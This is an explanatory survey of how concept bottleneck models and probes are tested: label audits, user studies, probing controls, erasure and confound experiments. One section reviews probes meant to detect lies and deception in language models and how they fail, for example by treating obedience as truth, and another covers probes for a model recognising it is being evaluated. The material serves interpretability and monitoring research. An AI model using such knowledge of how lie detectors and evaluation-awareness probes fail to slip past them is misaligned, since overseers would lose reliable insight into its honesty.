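A more direct check is to have a model label data that experts have already labelled. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) did this with three vision-language models, using the experts' list of concepts. The models were CLIP; Grounding DINO, which detects objects that a text describes; and LLaVA, which answers questions about an image. In the table, precision is the share of a model's positive labels that the experts also gave, and recall is the share of the experts' positive labels that the model also gave.

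| Dataset | CLIP, precision / recall | Grounding DINO, precision / recall | LLaVA, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (rendered shapes, 42 concepts) | 32% / 30% | 18% / 64% | 13% / 13% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces, 39 concepts) | 58% / 65% | 56% / 54% | 69% / 67% |
| CUB (birds, 112 concepts) | 53% / 58% | 97% / 90% | 92% / 66% |

The low scores on Shapes3D are surprising, since its concepts are simple colours, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suggest that the dataset's synthetic images are unlike the images these models saw in training.

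LLaVA's high precision on the birds may partly come from information about the species rather than from the image. Debole and colleagues gave LLaVA the class of each image before asking about a concept, so it might be able to answer a question about a cardinal's wings from the usual colour of cardinals, without using the picture. That answer would match the reference labels, which are the same for every bird of a species. On Shapes3D, the class only records whether the image contains a red pill, which reveals almost nothing about the colour of the wall.

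Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on the machine labels. On Shapes3D, the label-free design of Oikarinen and colleagues scored 0.96 on the main task (1 is perfect), close to the 0.99 of a bottleneck model trained on expert labels. On a measure of how well the features ranked images by concept, it scored 0.31, while the expert-trained model scored 0.99. Random ranking would score 0.5, so 0.31 is oddly low for an average over 42 concepts, and the exact figure may not mean much. The gap between the two models is still large, and it can't be inferred from their task scores.

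When language models also choose the concepts, some of the concepts can't be correct for any image. Debole and colleagues list examples from published vocabularies for the bird photographs, including "a loud, harsh cry", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse", which the filters meant to catch bad concepts failed to remove. A photograph contains no sound, so a feature named "a loud, harsh cry" can at best detect species that have such a cry. Even if the feature predicts its label well, it can only be correlated with the topic.

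Expert labels are also an imperfect standard. *Measuring What Matters* reviews the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept bottlenecks. It finds errors or uncertainty in the concept labels of six datasets and subjective concepts in eight.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Precision and recall measure how often a labeller is wrong, but not which examples are mislabelled. The labeller that marks "throwing" on exactly the baseball clips would have 90% precision and 90% recall, better than nearly every result in the table above. The table below compares its labels with ones that have the same error rate but randomly distributed errors.

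| Feature | Agreement with randomly wrong labels | Agreement with labels that follow baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless throwing detector | 90% | 90% |
| Baseball only | 82% | 100% |

The throwing detector still fits the labels best if the labelling errors are random, but the baseball feature fits best if the errors follow the topic. The overall error rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so an audit would have to report errors separately for baseball and for everything else.

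Even random errors can reduce a model's performance. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that wrong concept labels reduced it by 25% in some cases. They argue that some errors are unavoidable because annotators get tired or disagree, and because the random cropping common in image training can cut a concept out of the picture while its label stays. They cite an estimate that 12% of the animal images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, are mislabeled, and they expect concept labels to be wrong more often.

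To handle label errors, Penaloza and colleagues use a loss that treats the recorded labels as better than the model's own guesses, but not necessarily correct. During training, the model guesses the concept values, and the loss corrects it only where a guess differs from the recorded label. If the model gives the recorded label a probability p, ordinary cross-entropy pushes it towards that label with a strength proportional to 1 − p, while the new loss does so with a strength proportional to (1 − p)². At p = 0.9 the push is a tenth as strong, which reduces the pressure to fit every label exactly. Penaloza and colleagues report that this loss consistently beat cross-entropy on three real datasets, with and without added errors.

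The new loss seems less suited to labels that follow a topic. If a good throwing detector gives a wrong label a probability of only 0.1, the loss still pushes the detector towards that label with 90% of the usual strength. These pushes add up when the same error occurs on every baseball clip without a throw.

*Measuring What Matters* shows that which concepts the errors fall on can matter more than the number of errors. The task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. A simulated expert and a language model each corrected a bottleneck's concept predictions, and each was right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections recovered 42% of the accuracy that perfect corrections would have added, and the language model's only 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly over the concepts, while the language model's were concentrated on whether a robot had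 knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the accuracy gains swapped too.

The same benchmark also tested machine-made training labels. A bottleneck trained on correct labels for 12 concepts classified 77.6% of the robots correctly, and 85.7% after true values replaced its uncertain concept predictions. With the same replacement, a label-free bottleneck trained on CLIP's labels for those concepts fell from 71.9% to 53.6%, not far above guessing. Rounding its own concept scores to yes or no caused a similar drop. The model apparently relied on leakage, which any correction removes.

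### Whether people can use the concepts

Audits of labels do not show whether people can recognise the concepts in an explanation and do anything useful with them. In an early study, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), participants looked for 8, 16 or 32 concepts in a photograph and then predicted the model's output. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* as a sign that people find models with many concepts impractical, and they limited their own models to six concepts.

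*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes two later experiments. Dermatology experts judged skin images in one, and lay people played Blackjack in the other. According to Bogani and colleagues, the Blackjack experiment provides some evidence that changing a model's concepts helps people, particularly when the model is often wrong. But that experiment had only 13 participants per condition, and neither experiment included people working without the model, so it remained unclear how much the model helped.

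Bogani and colleagues' own studies are much larger, with 705 participants. Each participant classified either ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten birds as one of two sparrow species. The model was wrong about two of the ten. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's answer, some also saw its concepts, and some could also change those concepts and see the answer update.

| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
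|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On average, participants who saw the concepts did little better than those who saw only the answer, and none of the differences between the three kinds of support were statistically significant. The concepts helped more when the email model was wrong. Participants who saw them were then right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. On the sparrows, accuracy with adjustable concepts rose to 86% after Bogani and colleagues excluded the third of participants who never adjusted any. That was only just significantly better than with the answer alone (p = 0.049), and people who choose to adjust concepts may also be more careful.

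The participants' corrections roughly measure whether they recognised the concepts. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. With the emails, whose concepts included "time pressure" and "operational tone", the rates were 22% and 9%. These figures probably understate what people noticed, since many never changed anything. But they suggest that people are better at catching errors in visible markings than errors in tone and intent, which are easily confused with a topic.

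The sparrow study also used unusually clean labels. Bogani and colleagues note that when every bird of a species gets the same labels, one photographed from behind may still be labeled "striped breast". They therefore selected pictures in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, so participants could compare each concept with what they saw. Even with clean labels, a feature that tracks a topic would make few errors for users to catch, as long as the topic and the concept usually occur together.

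## Probing studies and their controls

Users can look for errors in a network's concepts, and researchers can also train a probe on the hidden representation to test whether a concept is there at all.

A probe needs examples with and without the concept. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built such a dataset for ambition. They took sentences from free e-books as templates and had GPT-4o write two versions of each, one that expresses ambition and one that doesn't. In one pair, Jake announces "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and Sarah posts "I need the followers to see this". Both sentences are about followers, so a probe can't tell them apart by topic.

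They ran the 11,854 ambition examples through several open language models and recorded the hidden representation h at every layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the concept is present:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights (4,096 for the model Llama-3-8B) and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy on the labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer on 70% of the examples and tested them on another 20%. On Llama-3-8B, the probes scored well above 50% at every stage except the first, where the last token's representation does not yet include any context.

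A score like this shows that the representation contains information that a weighted sum can use to separate the two sets of sentences. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, or that the information is about ambition, since verbs such as "aim" and "reach" might be more common in one set.

### Random labels

A representation with thousands of numbers gives a probe so many inputs that it might learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the representation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For comparison, they assigned each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can match them only by recognising each word and memorising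 its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as accurate on meaningless tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

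The method assumes that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where this assumption seems to fail. Its prompt-based probe predicted 74.5% of random tags correctly, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation can itself contain the information needed for the random task. The identity of each word is an obvious candidate.

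Researchers still use selectivity routinely. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) used it to track 12 linguistic properties through the training of two language models. For several properties, the probe's score rose and then levelled off, while the training loss was most sensitive to the probe's directions early in training and less sensitive later. How easily a probe can extract a property at a given point in training is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on it then.

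Random-label controls do not distinguish a probe that detects a concept from one that detects a correlated topic. In the video example, a probe that detects only baseball matches 90% of the real "throwing" labels and about 50% of randomly assigned labels, so its selectivity is 40 points. The imperfect throwing detector has the same selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property, but that inference is too strong if something else, such as the topic, also predicts the label.

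A better control keeps the suspected confound and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states from the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success.

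The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

The equivalent control for the clips shuffles the "throwing" labels among the baseball clips, and separately among the others. A probe that detects only baseball then scores 90% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity falls to zero. A perfect throwing detector still scores 10 points above the control. This control requires someone to first suspect baseball and label which clips show it.

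### What the words alone predict

For text, another check is to compare the probe with a much simpler *bag-of-words* classifier, which counts words and ignores their order. If this classifier predicts the labels as well as the probe does, the test gives no reason to think that the probe has found anything beyond vocabulary.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes that are supposed to detect whether a language model recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build these probes by subtracting the average representation of ordinary prompts from the average for prompts that announce an evaluation. They then measure how well the resulting direction sorts a standard set of 400 items, in which the "testing" items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests. A bag-of-words classifier separated the two groups with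 an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words such as "choice" and "write".

That comparison isn't quite fair, as Noël acknowledges, because the classifier learned from the test set's own labels and the probes did not. So Noël also built directions that carried no information about evaluation, using the same method as for a published probe but randomly adding or subtracting each example's contribution. These directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

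The wording of the prompts mattered too. Noël combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use and left the rest of the text unchanged. Directions from the same wording but different items were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction). Directions from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37. On four models from the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. Because the direction changes with the way an evaluation is announced, it's hard to say that it represents "being evaluated". These results don't show that models fail to represent being tested, and Noël doesn't claim that.

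### New topics and misleading cues

Testing a probe on topics missing from its training data would quickly expose the baseball feature, because that feature would not activate on cricket or snowball fights. A feature that detects balls in flight might still pass the test.

Another option is to keep the topic fixed and vary whether the concept is present. Abdelwahab and colleagues had a language model write three-paragraph stories in which ambition appeared only in the sentences linking the paragraphs. In the story they show, the probe's output rises above 0.5 when the words imply ambition and drops afterwards. The story's overall topic can't explain this change, but the vocabulary of the linking sentences might.

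Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, combined new topics, lexical baselines and deliberately misleading wording. They wanted to know whether a language model's hidden representation shows what a user's request requires, before the model writes any reply. Their probes predict three yes-or-no properties:

- whether the answer needs information from outside
- whether it needs calculation or other processing
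- whether the request changes something in the world, such as a booking

Half of the 1,600 training queries came from scenarios that each contained one query for each of the eight combinations of these properties, so a scenario's subject did not predict the labels. Of the 920 test queries, 400 came from five subject areas that Choo and colleagues kept out of those scenarios.

A separate set of 220 queries contained misleading cues. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many it lists. The answer is in the query, although the title suggests a need to look up live inventory. The table gives the share of queries for which each method got all three properties right. Random guessing would get 12.5%.

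| Method | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Sequences of words and characters | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes' score fell by about 34 points, probably because they had partly learned the cues that usually accompany each requirement and so made mistakes when a cue appeared without it. The oddness of the queries may also have contributed, since most classifiers do worse on unfamiliar text. On queries designed to mislead about just one property, where guessing would give 50%, the probes were right 73% of the time about outside information and 67% about processing, but 97% about changes to the world. That last property also depends most directly on the query's wording, because Choo and colleagues labelled it strictly by the verbs. For instance, "Find a hotel"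 never counts as a change, even if the user obviously plans to book.

The probes' lead over bag of words grew from 11 points on the ordinary queries to 22 on the misleading ones. So the hidden representation contains information about the requirements that none of the three baselines could get from the text. That information might be the requirement itself or a subtler correlate that depends on context, and this test can't distinguish the two. Probes on three other models did about as well on the misleading queries, scoring between 58% and 62%.

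The "silent" in the title refers to how the models performed when Choo and colleagues asked them directly. Given four worked examples, Llama classified 68% of the ordinary queries correctly, compared with 94% for the probes. The probes had been trained on 1,600 labelled examples, so the gap may reflect the prompt as much as the model. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use the information when they choose a tool.

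### Erasing the probed direction

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers can remove that information and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, an early language model, in *Amnesic Probing*. They tested, for example, whether BERT needs information about parts of speech to predict missing words. They found that how accurately a probe could predict a property did not correlate with how important that property was to the task.

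The basic operation subtracts the part of the representation that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Since other directions may carry the same information, the full procedure trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction as well, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance.

A probe's direction isolates a concept only if it encodes no other features. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found that a probe gave some weight to other features even under the most favourable conditions they could set up for it to learn only the concept's own.

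For example, suppose a network stores throwing, T, and baseball, N, as two separate numbers. It classifies a clip as baseball if N is above 0.5, so it doesn't use T. Suppose also that the "throwing" probe has learned the mixture T + 0.5·N. Erasing the probe's direction changes the second number from N to 0.8·N − 0.4·T. For a baseball clip with throwing, that number drops from 1 to 0.4, and the network no longer classifies the clip as baseball. Its accuracy on the 1,000 clips falls from 100% to 55%, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had relied on throwing.

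Erasure can also understate how much a network relies on a piece of information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) examined the common shortcut of removing a single direction. If a network stores the same value twice, erasing the copy that the probe reads leaves the other intact. Jiang found roughly this in small networks trained to track simple quantities, such as whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far. After the erasure, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, so a small effect on behaviour did not show that the network could do without the information.

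Removing many directions reduced accuracy far more than removing one. On two of the tasks, the small networks had lost less than 5% of their accuracy after the removal of one direction. After the removal of all the directions that the repeated procedure found, they lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. Two larger pretrained models lost 71% and 89% on the odd-or-even task, although the procedure rarely removed everything a linear probe could detect.

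An erasure result needs at least a refitted probe, to confirm that the information has gone, and a comparison with random directions. Neither addresses the problem that Kumar and colleagues found. A random set of directions controls for how much the researcher removed, but it is unlikely to contain much of the baseball direction. In the example above, removing random directions would probably not change the network's accuracy, which would make the false conclusion look stronger. A more relevant check would be whether a probe for baseball also got worse. The procedure also misses information that only a nonlinear method can read. In one of Jiang's runs, linear probes could no longer find the quantity, but the network still solved the task.

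### Probes for deception and lies

Deception is hard to probe for because deceptive text differs from honest text in many ways. The stress test in *Position* used two probes for Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on paired instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. All the test texts were harmless, so any text that a probe flagged was a false positive.

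Both probes raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of the sarcastic remarks, the "wrong answers only" games and the lines recited by an actor in rehearsal. The rate was below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's deceptive line. A recited lie and a translated lie have much the same content, so the probes can't have been responding to that content alone, and the dramatic framing may have mattered. On text in the voice of a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe raised false alarms 96% of the time and the other probe only 4%, so the two probes had evidently learned different things from their training data despite having the same name.

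von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to find out what such probes respond to. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the same model playing someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But the instruction to play a flat-earther appeared only with false answers, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same role-play instruction, and several probes collapsed.

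They also built three tests in which the true answer goes with the wrong cue:

- *Likelihood*: earlier rounds of a game reward false answers, so the model is more likely to give one.
- *Persona belief*: the instructions describe a character who privately believes the false answer.
- *Compliance*: the true answer breaks a formatting rule. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either (13) or [11].

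The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for von Klinski and colleagues' new probe and four of the earlier probes. An AUROC near 0 means that a probe consistently ranks false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Training data | Original instructions | Same instruction for both answers | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
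| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compliance column shows that the earlier probes had mostly learned to treat obedience as truth. The only one that scored well on this test ranked answers backwards on others. A large dataset did not prevent probes from confusing obedience with truth, since the probe with the lowest compliance score was trained on the most data, about 130,000 replies.

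The new probe learns from true and false statements too, but its training data also includes questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. Each question appears with both possible answers, labeled only by whether they are correct. In these examples, the true answer disobeys the instruction and is unlikely, so the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a substitute for truth.

The probe's perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since its training data removed the correlations with both. The role-play results are better evidence, because the probe was trained only on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. It scored at least 0.900 on role-play answers for all three models, with or without the shared instruction. Its scores were lowest for fictional characters, such as a Harry Potter wizard.

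Other confounds probably remain, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three cue tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play instruction. Another factor, which nobody has yet identified, was skewing its output.

The label "contradicts what the assistant would normally say" fits the new probe better than "lie", and much better than "deception". Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as its ordinary assistant, even when a user has asked it to play a part. *Position* counts the same kind of role-play as honest, so a probe that was perfect by one definition would fail a test based on the other. The new probe would probably flag every "wrong answers only" game. It also isn't clear how it would classify sincere mistakes, because the dataset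 leaves out questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong.

### What a well-controlled probe can establish

Suppose a throwing probe beats a control with labels shuffled within each sport, and still works on sports missing from its training data. It's reasonable to conclude that the representation contains information about throws, or about something that accompanies throws in every setting tested. The second possibility can't be ruled out entirely, but it becomes less likely with each new setting where the probe works. These results don't show whether the network uses the information. Testing that requires editing the inputs or changing the representation itself.

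A probe can fail to find information that the network contains. The information may be in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or in a layer that nobody probed.

Most of these controls also apply to concept supervision, because a supervised feature is itself a readout trained on concept labels. The random-label control takes more compute, since the whole network has to be trained on the random labels. High accuracy is also less informative than it is for an ordinary network, because the concept loss directly trains the supervised network to achieve it. If a probe detects throwing in a network trained without that label, the network learned something related to throwing on its own, which is at least mildly surprising.

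## Training experiments with known confounds

A researcher who suspects that a concept feature really tracks a topic first has to guess the topic. To avoid guessing, several groups trained networks on data whose correlations they knew or had planted. They then changed one thing at a time and recorded which features responded.

### Which parts of the picture matter

The bird photographs contain a known kind of confound. Every bird of a species has the same labels, so the label "white tail" is correlated with everything else typical of white-tailed species.

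Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained bottleneck models on these photographs and drew saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods of computing the maps highlighted the leg. Independently trained models gave similar maps, so joint training wasn't the cause. A later study, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), found that models could predict bill length when the bill wasn't visible.

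Saliency maps are weak evidence on their own, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing methods might not suit bottleneck models. Editing the image is a more direct test. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) erased the bill from a photograph, and their model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. When they erased the whole head, it still predicted two of the three with high confidence.

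In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on whole datasets. They blacked out either the part of the image that a concept refers to or an unrelated part, and compared how far each change moved the concept's score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data and model | Change after hiding the concept's own part | Change after hiding an unrelated part |
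|---|---|---|
| Synthetic triangles and squares | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, label-free design | 0.053 | 0.052 |

In the synthetic images, the shape in one position gives no information about the shape in another, and the features responded mainly to the correct position. In the bird images, they responded to unrelated body parts almost as much as to the relevant ones. Hiding a bird's tail, for example, did not change the predicted tail colour, and Raman and colleagues conclude that the model infers it from the head and body. Training encourages this because the labels include the tail colour even when the tail is out of view.

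Raman and colleagues also searched for the most damaging change they could make outside a concept's region. Even on the synthetic images, such a change could swing a concept's score from one extreme to the other in a seven-layer network with perfect concept accuracy. Regularisation and training on the altered images could not bring the average swing below 0.6 without reducing accuracy. So a feature can be sensitive to regions that never helped to predict its label. But the altered images may look like nothing in the training data, so the masking test is probably a better guide to what a feature uses on ordinary images.

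### What else a concept score contains

Concept scores can also carry information about the main task. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis from knee x-rays using a single concept at a time. A predictor that received the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Jointly trained bottlenecks with the same single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a bottleneck with all ten concepts. A predicted concept can produce errors that much lower than the true one only if its score contains additional information, presumably the severity of the disease.

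Sequential training should remove the incentive for this, because the concept predictor never learns the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that the concept scores still carried extra information. They removed all the 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict the concepts "is 4" and "is 5", so the right answer was always no. A second network then used only these two scores to tell odd digits from even ones. It should have been right half the time, but it reached 69%.

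Their explanation is that a score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that this distance differs among the other digits. The "is 4" scores correlated at −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most. That direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Rounding the scores to yes or no removes most of this information when there are few concepts. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, rounding brought accuracy back down to about 50% on data whose concept labels were uninformative by design. It works less well with many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues defined 100 meaningless concepts by cutting the space of images with random planes. A model using the continuous scores classified digits as odd or even with 92% accuracy, and one using the rounded scores reached 78%.

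They also tested what happens when a concept is missing from the labels. The task was to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the concept labels covered only the first two. A classifier given the true signs of those two had an AUROC of 0.875, while a jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of the bottleneck's two features predicted the sign of the third number with an AUROC of about 0.75, whereas a feature that represented only its own concept would score 0.5. Adding a spare, unlabelled feature didn't solve the problem, because it didn't reliably pick up the missing concept.

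### Scoring impurity

Mahinpei and colleagues could use 0.5 as the benchmark because their concepts were independent. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, extended the idea to correlated concepts. They train a small network to predict each true concept j from the feature for concept i, and enter its AUROC in row i and column j of a matrix, π(Ĉ,C). A second matrix, π(C,C), holds the same quantities with the true value of concept i in place of the feature. The *oracle impurity score* measures how far apart the two matrices are:

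OIS = (2/k)·‖π(Ĉ,C) − π(C,C)‖

Here k is the number of concepts, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model of the 1,000 video clips has a perfect "baseball" feature and a "throwing" feature that detects only baseball. The "baseball" row is then the same in both matrices, and only the "throwing" row differs:

| Predictor | AUROC for throwing | AUROC for baseball |
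|---|---|---|
| True value of throwing | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Feature named "throwing" | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The differences are −0.1 and 0.1, so the score is √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14. On clips where throwing and baseball are independent, the same model's differences grow to −0.5 and 0.5, and its score rises to 0.71. The mixture T + 0.5·N scores 0.10 on the original clips and 0.50 on the independent ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correlations between concepts didn't change how the score ranked methods, but a low score on strongly correlated data is still not very reassuring.

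A second measure, the *niche impurity score*, accounts for information spread over several features. It hides the features that correlate with a concept and tests whether the remaining features can still predict that concept.

To check that the scores detect hidden information, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built two sets of features by hand for five concepts. In both sets, a feature lay between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if absent. The exact value within the range was random in the pure set but encoded the other four concepts in the impure set. Ordinary concept accuracy is perfect for both, but the oracle impurity score was 4.7% for the pure set and 22.6% for the impure one.

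They then added a confound to simple pictures of shapes by giving each class its own background colour in 75% of its training images. A bottleneck trained on these images predicted the concepts on clean images about as accurately as one trained without the colours. However, it did much worse at the main task, even though the concepts fully determine the answer, and its impurity scores were higher. The concept features had apparently encoded the background colour as well as the right concepts, so the final classifier came to depend on the colour.

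Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that supervision alone may not be enough for pure concept representations. They base this mainly on results for *concept whitening*, a method that removes correlations between features and rotates them to line up with labelled concepts. Its features were at least as impure as those of methods that use no concept labels. Ordinary bottlenecks had the purest features of any method they compared, so the design seems to matter as well as the labels.

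### How strong the correlation has to be

In those experiments the extra information came from the task or from the other concepts, and the features still predicted the right labels. Heidemann and colleagues set up conditions in which a feature could learn the wrong concept altogether, which is a more serious error. They rendered 10,000 images, each containing two to four shapes from a set of six. They varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together in different versions of the dataset, then tested each network on images where the two were uncorrelated.

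Accuracy on the torus stayed high at every level of correlation. Accuracy on the icosphere stayed high until the correlation reached about 0.9, then dropped. With less training data, it dropped at a lower correlation.

The number of informative examples probably explains this. If two concepts each occur in half the images and have a correlation of ρ, only one of them occurs in (1 − ρ)/2 of the images. For throwing and baseball, with a correlation of 0.8, that is a tenth of the clips. At 0.9 it is a twentieth, or about 500 of the 10,000 images. The limit isn't universal, though. In Mueller and colleagues' text experiments, probes already got worse above a correlation of 0.5.

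Heidemann and colleagues also trained networks on every pair of shapes with a correlation of 1. Four of the 15 pairs show the range of results:

| Pair that always appeared together | Accuracy on the first shape | Accuracy on the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Icosphere and torus | 43% | 99.5% |
| Cube and torus | 44% | 100% |
| Cube and sphere | 66% | 78% |
| Sphere and cylinder | 72% | 71% |

The "icosphere" feature had probably become a second torus detector, which would explain its accuracy of 43%. If an image contains two, three or four different shapes picked at random, the torus and the icosphere are both present or both absent about 44% of the time, so a torus detector would identify icospheres with about that accuracy.

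When the torus or the cone was paired with another shape, it usually kept its accuracy while the other shape lost accuracy. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the torus and the cone are easier to learn because they look distinctive. That would put a concept such as throwing at a disadvantage against a baseball field, which fills the frame for a whole clip, while a throw lasts about a second.

A correlation between two concepts could also lower accuracy on a third. When the cube always appeared with the torus, accuracy on the cylinder fell to 77%, although the cylinder wasn't correlated with either. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on the cylinder by 21 points. The shared network had probably failed to learn features that cubes and cylinders have in common.

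None of this showed up on an ordinary test set with the same correlations as the training data, but it did when Heidemann and colleagues split the test images. They compared accuracy on images that contain both concepts or neither with accuracy on images that contain only one. On the bird photographs, accuracy on the second group was lower for strongly correlated attributes. The split can mislead, however. On German traffic signs, it suggested that a network had learned the digit 1 better than the digit 2. But when the researchers erased the 1 from a sign, neither digit's score changed much, and when they erased the 2, both did.

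### Explanations that separated confounded features

Concept labels have also overcome a perfect confound. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents in a simple two-dimensional world to pick the odd one out of four objects. During training, one object differed from the other three in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could earn every reward by attending to any one of these. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which property it had learned to follow.

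Some agents also had to predict short sentences about the objects and about their own choices, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". For any one agent, the sentences mentioned only a single property. They were an auxiliary training target, and the agent didn't receive them as input.

| Training | Chose unique colour | Chose unique shape | Chose unique texture |
|---|---|---|---|
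| No explanations | 55.4% | 24.2% | 15.4% |
| Explanations of colour only | 95.5% | | |
| Explanations of shape only | | 87.5% | |
| Explanations of texture only | | | 86.2% |

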